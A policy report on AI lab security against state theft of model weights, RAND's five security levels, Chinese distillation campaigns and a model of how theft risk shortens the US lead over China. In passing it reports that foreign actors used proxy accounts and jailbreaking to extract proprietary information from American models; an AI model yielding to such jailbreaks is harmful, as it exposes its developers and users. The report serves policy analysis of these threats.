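# Officials' confidence in AI lab security and its effect on race policy

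## Model weights, the national lead and why security matters to it

Governments that treat artificial intelligence as a contest between countries usually measure who is ahead by lead time, which is how long a rival would need to match the leader's current capability. Officials (heads of government, ministers, legislators, agency leaders and their staff) use these estimates to set race policy, the government choices about how fast AI should develop relative to a rival. Race policy includes funding, regulation, rules for releasing models, export controls and negotiation. For the United States, the rival is nearly always China.

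Any estimate of lead time depends on an assumption about theft, even if no one states it. Suppose an adviser tells a minister that the country's best model is a year ahead of the rival's, and a month later the rival's intelligence service copies it. The country then leads only in what the copy does not include, such as the chips to run the model on a large scale and the staff to build the next one. If the minister loosened a rule or turned down a negotiation during that month because a year seemed comfortable, that decision was based on a lead the country no longer has.

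A year is a realistic figure for the example. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey guided by over 100 experts, estimated that the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, were less than a year ahead of the best models that anyone can download. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have become especially important suppliers of downloadable models, so the gap gives a rough idea of the American lead, though American companies also publish models and a Chinese company can keep its best one private.

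### What a thief would take

A rival that steals a model copies a file containing its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. For the largest models the file is terabytes in size, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that copying it is trivial for someone with unrestricted access.

According to RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, a model's weights are worth more than anything else a lab holds because they are the end product of training. Training a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time, takes enormous computing power, a huge body of data and methods for using both efficiently. It reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only computing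 power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the model's architecture, its structure before training, which a thief might work out from the weights. The thief avoids the training cost and, more importantly for lead time, months of work. The thief can also remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

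Distillation, another way of catching up, means training one model on the outputs of another. Public debate often confuses it with theft of weights, but the distiller needs an account with the service rather than access to the data center, and ends up with a different model that imitates some of the original's abilities. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese companies were systematically distilling American models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). The agencies accused six companies, and the targets were Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the companies it accused of copying its models, according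 to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

In a November report with the House Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarizes the report as saying that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' outputs. "Much" is hard to test, and the two Republican chairmen were also arguing for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems. But if they are even partly right, Chinese developers can erode some of the American lead by using these outputs, however well the labs guard their weights. An official who is rightly confident that the weights are secure could therefore still overestimate the lead.

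A rival can also steal algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to build and train models. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) called these secrets much harder to secure than weights, since one may be only a few lines of code. RAND made the same point about architecture, noting that an engineer can memorize it and that many more people need to know it. Thiergart's example was a Google engineer who took over 500 documents on chip design. A stolen method speeds up the rival's own research but doesn't provide a finished model, so its effect on the lead arrives later and is harder to trace.

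### Five levels of protection

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways attackers could obtain model weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to military takeover. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker a system at each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
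|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, basic control over who can open sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that make copying hard, a program against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
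| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

The SL4 limit on outgoing data is meant to slow the theft of model weights, which are very large files. Copying two terabytes through a connection capped at one megabyte per second would take about 23 days, giving a security team a fair chance of noticing. Some of RAND's experts thought such caps extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to ordinary work.

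The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for national policy because the scale starts to cover foreign intelligence services at SL4. AI Frontiers described the attackers at the top of the scale as organizations of 1,000 or more people who can run an operation for years, recruiting employees while they tamper with hardware and probe the network. In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. The definitions of SL1 to SL4 describe systems that can "likely" thwart their attackers, while the definition of SL5 describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The experts agreed much less about the top of the scale than about the bottom. A few thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and some thought no system could seriously hinder the best state operations.

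### Where the developers stand

Frontier labs publish little about their security. Bengio and colleagues found that some had committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which is roughly equivalent to SL3, and that others had made no public security commitment. They also cited research suggesting that AI data centers may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

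Outside estimates are similar. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years. In May 2025 she estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward a solid SL3, that the most advanced had perhaps begun some SL4 work, and that a few were far lower. She stressed that no lab states its level publicly and that the estimate was her own.

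In December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* noted that Reuters could not verify the report and that neither company had immediately commented. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, added that Anthropic's own August risk report acknowledged gaps in its defenses against state hackers and sophisticated insiders. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for an exact level, but their account fits Thiergart's estimate from a year and a half earlier, and Anthropic had little reason to admit a weakness it did not have. If both estimates are about right, the leading labs moved little on RAND's scale over that period, while their models became far more valuable to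 steal.

World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the protections at Anthropic and OpenAI. In her view, neither company had fully reached SL3, which is far short of what it would take to stop a state like China. Higher levels require cutting systems off from outside networks, tightly controlling the supply chain and limiting staff access, and she warned that this would slow model improvement. Another obstacle is that companies can't do all of this alone. Bengio and colleagues noted that developers have no access to the classified threat intelligence that governments hold, and that securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years.

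### The public record of theft

As of December 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen model weights. RAND did count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, neither of which involved a rival state breaking into a lab. The two were a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

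The accusations of 2026 have mostly concerned distillation. The *Financial Times* story described weak defenses, not a theft. At the end of September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, asked five American companies for data on attempts to reach their weights. Alper's Reuters dispatch about the letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reported that few cases of stolen weights are known. This doesn't rule out thefts, but it is far from evidence of a successful state operation. Khanna had to ask the companies how often anyone had tried, even though he sits on the relevant committee.

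Officials should take rather little comfort from this. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. RAND noted that most advanced, persistent intruders go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lab that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a government may have intelligence reasons.

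In a hypothetical example, an analyst starts with a 20 percent probability that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights in the past two years, and thinks such a theft would have come to light one time in four. If none has come to light, that probability should fall only to about 16 percent, and it would fall to zero only if every theft came to light.

But there are some reasons to doubt that Chinese companies hold current American models. They would have less need for fraudulent accounts and proxy networks if they already had the weights. A thief who released a stolen model, or sold access to it, would also risk exposure, because researchers are developing methods for telling whether one model descends from another. These reasons apply less to an intelligence service, which might keep a stolen model for its own use.

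### From confidence to policy

If the labs are near SL3, officials who believe the labs can keep out a determined state are mistaken. This mistake can make their believed lead, the lead time they assume when making decisions, longer than the theft-adjusted lead, which is the expected lead time after allowing for the chance that weights are stolen. It changes policy if officials then choose differently because they assume the longer lead.

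Three results might follow. A government could accelerate, because a large lead that nobody can steal seems worth extending. It could let other safeguards weaken through risk compensation, in which people who feel safer because of one protection tend to take more risk or drop other precautions. It could also neglect to make a contingency plan in case a rival steals the weights.

Any step in this chain can fail. Officials seldom say what they believe about lab security, and some may never have considered it. Leaving theft out of an estimate of the lead is the same error whether it comes from inattention or confidence, but better information about the labs would correct it only when it comes from confidence. The policy may also come before the estimate, since a government that wants speed for economic or military reasons may pick whatever figure supports it.

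The opposite hypothesis is that a secure lead gives a country room for caution. A government that trusts its lead can use part of it for testing, stricter rules or talks with the rival, while one that expects theft at any moment gains nothing by waiting and may decide to use its advantage before it disappears. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) lend this view some support in *AI Security Priorities*, arguing that theft could erase years of advantage and make race dynamics worse. The leaders they consulted from industry, government and civil society ranked a national strategy for deterring such theft as the top priority. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security services to the labs, a conflict of interest they disclose, but the reasoning does not depend on it.

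The two hypotheses make different predictions about speed and safeguards, but both predict little contingency planning. A government that is confident in its labs' security has little reason to prepare for a theft, whether that confidence makes it reckless or patient.

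## What officials have said about lab security and the American lead

Confidence in lab security can distort American policy only if officials have it, and few have said publicly that they do. In 2025 and 2026 American officials often spoke about the size of the lead over China and about Chinese theft, but they seldom connected the two. Officials who boasted about the lead said little about lab security. Most of those who did discuss it doubted that the labs were secure.

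### Claims about the lead

President Trump said repeatedly in 2026 that the US leads China in AI. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, checked three of his January claims for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Telangana Today's *US ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026) and The Morung Express' *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026) quote him from July and August, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China* covers an interview with his former attorney Michael Cohen. David Sacks, Trump's former AI and crypto czar, has given numbers for the lead, most recently in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

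| Date | Speaker and setting | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sacks, then in office | Chinese models are three to six months behind | Tuquero |
| January 13, 2026 | Trump, CBS Evening News interview | Leading "by a tremendous amount" | Tuquero |
| January 16, 2026 | Trump, Mar-a-Lago | Leading "by a lot" | Tuquero |
| January 21, 2026 | Trump, speech in Davos | Leading "by a lot" | Tuquero |
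| January 21, 2026 | Sacks, on stage in Davos | Still in the lead, with better models and chips | Tuquero |
| June 2026 | Sacks, out of office | A lead of six to nine months | Axios |
| July 27, 2026 | Trump, to reporters on Air Force One | Leading "substantially" | Telangana Today |
| August 2026 | Trump, White House event for technology and finance executives | "Way ahead" of China | The Morung Express |
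| After late July 2026 | Trump, interview with Cohen | Leading "by a lot" | Washington Examiner |

PolitiFact rated the January claim Half True. The United States led, but industry leaders and outside experts estimated its lead in months. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put it at six months. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, estimated that a Chinese company matches the best new American model within about six to 18 months. The American advantage was clearer in chips, although Trump's administration allowed Nvidia to sell China its second most powerful AI chips on the day of his CBS interview.

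That assessment leaves out model theft. Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said the United States could lose its edge by selling advanced chips to China, damaging ties with other democracies, keeping out talented researchers or harming its universities. Tuquero cites a research institute's estimate that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023. That estimate also compares models without adjusting for theft. If specialists can discuss the lead at length without mentioning theft, a president's silence about it is weak evidence of what he believes about the labs.

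In June 2025 Sacks cited an American lead of only a few months to argue that overly strict export controls could backfire. A year later he estimated a longer lead and warned that restricting access to the most advanced American models would undercut Trump's strategy, as Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported. Trump, who thinks the lead is large, said in August that regulation must not stifle the industry. Officials thus favored much the same policy whether they cited a short lead or a long one, which suggests that their preference for speed came before their estimates.

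### What the White House and Congress wrote down

The Trump administration set out its approach to lab security in a short passage of its *2025 AI Action Plan*, issued on July 23, 2025. It told the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to work with leading developers on protection against hackers, insiders and other threats. The passage sets no standard for the companies and gives no deadline. CAISI, an office in the Commerce Department, has since worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on security, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*.

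The administration asked much more of the data centers that will run AI for the military and the intelligence agencies. They must withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's SL5, and the plan calls for new technical standards to meet that requirement. The drafters understood what it takes to keep out a state, and their call for new standards suggests they did not believe commercial data centers already met that bar.

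Elsewhere in the plan, the administration encouraged open-weight models, which anyone can download, and left developers to choose between open and closed release. This suggests the White House did not see the weights of every strong model as a national secret, though it may have had models below the frontier in mind when it wrote this.

In June 2025, House Republicans John Moolenaar and Darin LaHood and House Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi and Josh Gottheimer introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would require the National Security Agency to write an "AI Security Playbook" on the weaknesses of advanced AI systems and how to respond to attacks. FedScoop reported that Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly, both members of the Intelligence Committee, introduced a Senate version that November.

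The House bill was still a proposal in January 2026, but Congress had already written part of it into the annual defense act. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (U.S. Congress, 2025), in force since December 18, 2025, requires the NSA's director to develop guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The director must identify weaknesses in advanced AI and the parts of the supply chain that would most help a rival. The section places these duties on the NSA alone. Companies may cooperate, but the section does not require them to follow the guidance.

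The people behind these measures do not seem to trust the labs, but the measures do not show a wish to slow down. Moolenaar doubted the security of American AI, but when he introduced the playbook bill he still said that "the U.S. must win the AI race", according to MeriTalk.

### The critics and their common source

Two weeks after the Action Plan appeared, Arnold (2025), a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, criticized the administration in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* for favoring light regulation while the most advanced research remained "critically vulnerable to theft and sabotage". He argued that secure data centers and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. For the riskiest models, he proposed government-audited data centers, secrecy rules like those for state secrets, and federal vetting of staff.

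LawAI, a legal research group, made a similar point in its commentary on the Action Plan. It welcomed the plan's attention to lab security and repeated the warning of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the labs were not equipped to keep China from stealing their model weights and algorithmic secrets.

Much of Arnold's evidence came from an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a company with ties to the federal government. By his account, the company had extraordinary inside access and found weaknesses at every stage of building a model. An attacker could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000. Chinese components in the hardware could give an intelligence service a way in, and developers often had no other supplier. Hackers could work out a small model's architecture from its hardware's power use alone. Gladstone also judged that Chinese intelligence probably already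 had access to important secrets, including model weights.

Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, cited the same report to the House Select Committee on China for the claim that insiders believe hostile states regularly steal frontier weights. Two senators who wrote to AI companies that month also relied on an unnamed "April 2025 report" about Chinese espionage against AI labs, probably Gladstone's. So when several people in Washington say the labs are insecure, they are sometimes relying on the same evidence.

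Thiergart's estimate and the *Financial Times* report independently support the general claim that defenses are weak, but the claim that theft is regular rests on what unnamed insiders believe.

### April 2026

Chinese theft of AI became a major subject in Washington in April 2026, beginning with an April 16 hearing of the House Select Committee on China. Its chairman, Moolenaar, said China would buy what it could and "steal what they cannot", Quaggin reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

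Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, which makes his testimony more telling than a critic's would be. He put the American lead at about seven months and said Beijing could erase it by stealing trade secrets and model weights. His written testimony called the protection of weights "likely insufficient". He went further when Ro Khanna asked whether distillation was the biggest threat. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party quote him as replying, "We are not in a position to safeguard" weights if the party decides to steal them. He did not estimate how much the risk of theft should shorten the seven-month lead.

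A week later, on April 23, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American models. According to Asia Times, he wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and used jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, to expose proprietary information. Defense One (2026) noted that he named no companies. But in February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

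Kratsios warned in his memorandum that distillation let foreign companies strip out security features and match American models on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, but he added that the results did "not replicate the full performance of the original". A stolen copy of the weights would replicate it exactly, so his reassurance doesn't extend to weight theft. An official who knew only this memorandum could conclude that AI theft does modest harm.

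The word "theft" adds to the confusion because officials also use it for distillation, which extracts a model's abilities without copying its weights. Kratsios described the distillation campaigns as efforts "to steal American AI", according to Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft*. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains that the act would require assessments of these extraction attacks and a public list of those responsible, who could face sanctions. Someone who warns about "model theft" in this sense may have no opinion on whether a spy could copy the weights.

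On April 29, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, both Republicans, sent nine questions to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and requested answers by late May. The text is in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). The senators asked whether each company believed it could "robustly secure model weights" against Chinese attackers and, if not, what it would need. They also asked how many people could access the weights, how many of those were Chinese nationals, and whether the company would notify the government of a suspected theft. They compared stealing weights to taking a finished product rather than a blueprint.

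Banks and Grassley were evidently worried. But even though Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, they had to ask the companies for basic facts, as Khanna did five months later.

### Counterintelligence and the allies

At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on July 21, former officials from Republican and Democratic administrations said that American agencies had not kept up with Chinese spying on AI companies. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind", partly because the fight against terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's intelligence service would now be looking at the frontier companies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) adds that the White House had told national security agencies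 to help safeguard advanced AI, but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum research.

In August, the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed that the NSA run a three-year pilot program for sharing intelligence on threats with frontier developers, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The program would ease the shortage of threat intelligence that Bengio and colleagues noted, and the proposal implies that the committee thought existing arrangements fell short.

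In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI models would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months, according to Axios. They were talking about what attackers could do with AI, not whether the labs can protect it, although better attack tools also make the labs easier to steal from. Ministers in London, Brussels or Beijing may see American lab security quite differently from officials in Washington.

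### The few statements of confidence

The clearest public statement in the labs' favor comes from advisers. In *Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that American companies had "invested heavily" in protecting their weights through cybersecurity and programs against insider threats. It argued that distillation was dangerous because it gets around these defenses.

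CNAS described what companies had spent but did not claim that their defenses would stop a state, so its account does not establish that the weights are safe and distillation is the remaining gap. Its paper also lists industrial espionage among the ways China tries to overcome its shortage of computing power. Mahmood had distinguished effort from adequate protection in April. He quoted Anthropic's security chief, who said in 2023 that he probably spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the weights. In the next sentence, Mahmood judged current protection inadequate.

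The Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank, took a different view in its response to the Action Plan. It wrote that today's frontier models "may not yet require strict security", but warned that later ones could carry risks akin to nuclear proliferation. Someone who accepts this can be relaxed about lab security today even if they think it is weak.

### What the silence might mean

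When officials say how large the American lead is without mentioning theft, they may trust the labs to prevent theft, may never have considered it, or may doubt that it would make much difference. Trump came closest to revealing which applies to him on July 27, when a reporter on Air Force One asked him whether China was stealing American intellectual property. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the administration would investigate distillation. Trump replied that "they're looking at us, and we're looking at them", then went back to talking about the size of the lead.

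Someone who trusted the labs could easily have answered that American companies protect their models well. Trump instead seemed to accept that both countries spy and to think the American lead was large enough to survive it. His reply was offhand and the question was about intellectual property in general, so this is weak evidence, but it is more consistent with doubting that theft matters much than with trusting the labs' security.

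Other evidence also suggests that officials are calm about model theft. The Action Plan promotes open-weight models, and Kratsios played down how well distilled models perform. The American lead in chips gives officials another reason for calm, since a thief who stole model weights would not gain that lead. But the administration weakened that reason when it allowed the chip sales in January.

Inattention to lab security is a poor explanation for the White House as a whole, whose own plan had addressed the subject by July 2025. Inattention better explains the estimates of the American lead. Sacks could have reached his estimate of six to nine months by comparing Chinese and American models, without considering whether someone might steal the next one. Different offices may also handle the two subjects, so the people who worry about espionage may never correct the estimate the president hears.

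Officials may also know more about lab security than they say publicly. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that the two companies gave House committee staff separate classified briefings in April 2026, where they discussed their newest models and the White House memorandum. Officials who learn of a weakness in a classified briefing can't repeat it, and a president preparing to meet Xi Jinping has little reason to reveal one. Interviews or an anonymous survey of officials and congressional staff would show what they believe much better than their speeches do.

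Public evidence gives little support to the premise that officials are confident in lab security. Many of those who have addressed the subject directly doubt that the labs are secure, and the favorable statements come from think tanks, which stop short of saying that the weights are safe from a state. Most of the doubters, however, are lawmakers, former officials and outside experts. Trump and Sacks have made the most prominent claims about the American lead, but those claims don't mention the security of weights. Confidence may still influence the few people who set race policy, but indifference and a failure to connect lab security with the lead explain their public remarks at least as well.

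## How a belief about theft changes an estimate of the lead

When Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026, he did not mention theft. Even a high risk of stolen weights would have taken little more than a month off his figure, so the omission hardly mattered. But leaving the same risk out of a projected two-year lead would overstate it by more than nine months. Both corrections use a hypothetical risk, since nobody has measured the real one, but any constant risk of theft would take more off a longer lead.

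### The shorter of two times

A rival can match the leader's best model by building an equally capable one, which takes time L. L reflects any help the rival gets from published research, smuggled chips and distillation, but not from stolen weights. The rival can also steal the model after time T and start using the copy after a further delay d. During that delay, it has to move a very large file, work out how to run the model and set up the hardware. The lead ends when the rival succeeds by either route, so it is the shorter of L and T + d.

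Nobody knows T in advance, so an estimate needs an assumption about it. The simplest is a constant theft rate, λ, which means that a theft is equally likely in every month until one happens. The probability of no theft in t months is then e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. A 50 percent annual chance of theft gives a λ of about 0.058 per month, and a 5 percent chance gives about 0.0043.

The expected lead follows if d is shorter than L. (Otherwise the rival finishes its own model before it can use a stolen one.) The lead lasts at least d months, because a thief who copied the model today would still need that long to use it. It lasts beyond some later month s, up to month L, only if no theft happened in the first s − d months, and the probability of that is e^(−λ(s−d)). Adding up these probabilities from month d to month L, by integration, and then adding the guaranteed d months gives the theft-adjusted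 lead:

d + (1 − e^(−λ(L−d))) / λ

Suppose, for illustration, that a thief needs two months to use a stolen model, officials put the chance of theft at 5 percent a year, and the true chance is 50 percent.

| Rival's own catch-up time (L) | Expected lead at 5% annual odds (believed) | Expected lead at 50% annual odds (true) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.9 months | 6.3 months | 0.6 months |
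| 12 months | 11.8 months | 9.6 months | 2.2 months |
| 24 months | 23.0 months | 14.5 months | 8.5 months |

Officials who badly misjudge lab security misestimate the lead by about 18 days when the rival is seven months behind, and by eight and a half months when it is two years behind.

A 50 percent chance of theft is less extreme than it may seem because a thief has several targets. If three labs had equally good models and each had a 20 percent annual risk of losing its weights, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 49 percent, assuming the risks are independent. Assuming a constant rate is cruder, since attempts probably become more frequent as models become more valuable, while defenses may improve.

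### Why the error grows with the lead

A longer lead gives a thief more time and the leader more to lose. When the rival is seven months behind, a theft helps it only in the first five months, because a later one would deliver a model the rival was about to match anyway. At the true odds in the example, the chance of a theft in those five months is 25 percent. When the rival is two years behind, a theft helps it at any point in the first 22 months, and the chance of one is 72 percent. An immediate theft shortens the lead by five months in the first case and 22 in the second. As long as a theft in the useful period, L−d, is fairly unlikely, the expected loss is roughly λ(L−d)²/2, so doubling that period quadruples the loss.

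The risk of theft also limits the expected lead to d + 1/λ, however slow the rival's own work. That limit is about 19 months if the annual odds of theft are 50 percent and almost 20 years if they are 5 percent. An official who wrongly trusts the labs could therefore believe that slowing a rival's own progress will extend the lead more or less indefinitely, when most of the benefit runs out within a couple of years.

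An adviser who gives a minister only the average of 14.5 months also leaves out how widely the outcomes vary. At the true odds, a two-year lead has a 28 percent chance of lasting the full two years and a 44 percent chance of ending within 12 months.

### A thief who is already inside

This assumes that the thief starts outside the lab. If a foreign intelligence service already has a way in, T is zero and the lead is d, or two months in the example, however far behind the rival's own models are. That possibility deserves some weight because Gladstone AI judged that Chinese intelligence probably already had such access.

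Gladstone's judgment can affect an official's estimate even if the official does not accept it. If there is a 20 percent chance that a thief is already inside, and the annual odds of theft are otherwise the reassuring 5 percent, the expected lead over a rival two years behind falls from 23.0 months to 18.8. A thief with lasting access also does more damage than one who has to break in again for each new model. Lasting access lets the thief copy each model as the lab finishes it, so the lead stays at about two months until someone closes the way in.

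Distrust can distort the estimate too. If the true chance of theft is 5 percent a year and nobody has broken in, an official who is certain that China is already inside the labs would plan for a lead of two months when the expected lead is 23. That error is larger than any in the table. Public evidence can't settle whether overconfidence or distrust is the more likely mistake.

### Gaps that researchers have measured

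Several organizations measure how far Chinese or openly available models have trailed, though nobody can observe L for today's best model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many benchmarks (standardized tests) into one index. For each day since 2023, it identifies the best Chinese model and finds the last date when the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal.

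Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, a rough stand-in for China and the United States, uses a similar method. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model's lead is statistically significant. Requiring the open model to score higher adds two months to the estimated gap.

CAISI (2026), part of the American government, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro using a method from educational testing that treats models like students and tasks like exam questions, so that a model's score reflects how hard its tasks were. It then did the same for a model from the Chinese company Z.ai in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has compared open and closed models on hacking skills alone, and Clark (2026) quotes its results in *Import AI 465*.

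| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, about 4 in hacking skills |
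| Clark, quoting UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |

The estimated lead depends on which tests are used. By DeepSeek's own reported results, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. The gap was wider on tests CAISI included that no developer could have trained on. V4 Pro scored 74 percent to 81 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a public set of software tasks, but 44 percent to 78 percent on an unpublished set. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones.

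Even a single index can yield several estimates of the lag. In early 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, yet Epoch's main estimate of the open models' lag is four months.

These gaps already include the effect of any copying that has taken place. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) describes several thefts from the American AI industry. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 Linwei Ding became the first person convicted of AI-related economic espionage, for taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. Shortly before the hearing that April, hackers took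 four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. If any of this material helped Chinese developers, the measured gap is already shorter as a result.

The same applies to distillation. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder, whose report linked the accusation to test results for Moonshot's Kimi K3. If he is right, Kimi K3's scores already reflect the distillation, and an analyst who shortened a measured gap of seven months to allow for it would count the same copying twice.

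A measured gap does leave out any model that an intelligence service stole and kept for its own use, since that model would not appear in a public comparison. It also leaves out thefts that have not happened yet. Someone who uses seven months to forecast how long the newest American model will stay ahead is treating it as L, and should still allow for future theft of weights. The correction is small for the gaps in the table, apart from Epoch's 14-month extreme. If the gap is between four and eight months, believing the odds of theft are 5 percent when they are 50 percent inflates the estimated lead by less than a month.

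### Models that nobody outside has tested

Published estimates of the gap mostly compare publicly available models, which do not always include the best American ones. Epoch AI notes that leading closed labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its figure may understate the true gap. The difference can be large. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. On a test of writing software exploits, CAISI gave it a score of 57 percent, against 41 percent for GPT-5.5, the best publicly released model in the comparison, and 21 percent for GLM-5.2.

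If American labs finish their best models four months before releasing them, while Chinese companies release theirs immediately, a published gap of seven months would mean a real gap of 11. With the same odds as before, the error from trusting the labs too much would rise from 0.6 months to 1.8. Chinese companies may also be holding models back, and if both sides did so for equally long, the published gap would be about right.

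Withholding a model also makes theft matter more relative to distillation, because few outsiders have the access to an unreleased model that distillation requires. Secrecy does not in itself stop anyone from stealing the weights, which are on the lab's servers from the day training ends. Officials who expect a hidden model to add to the lead are therefore relying on the lab's security for that extra time.

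### Anthropic's projection for 2028

Long leads appear mostly in projections. In *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic wrote that the United States led China by "at least several months" and that it might be possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if the United States and its allies acted quickly. In the favorable one of the paper's two scenarios, the American lead is still growing in 2028, and China does not match that year's new American models until 2029 or 2030.

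The projection depends on ending Chinese companies' access to American chips, which they smuggle in or use through data centers abroad, and to American models, which they distill and use to speed up their own research. Anthropic thinks this access, along with the talent of Chinese researchers, is why Chinese models have stayed close despite a severe shortage of computing power.

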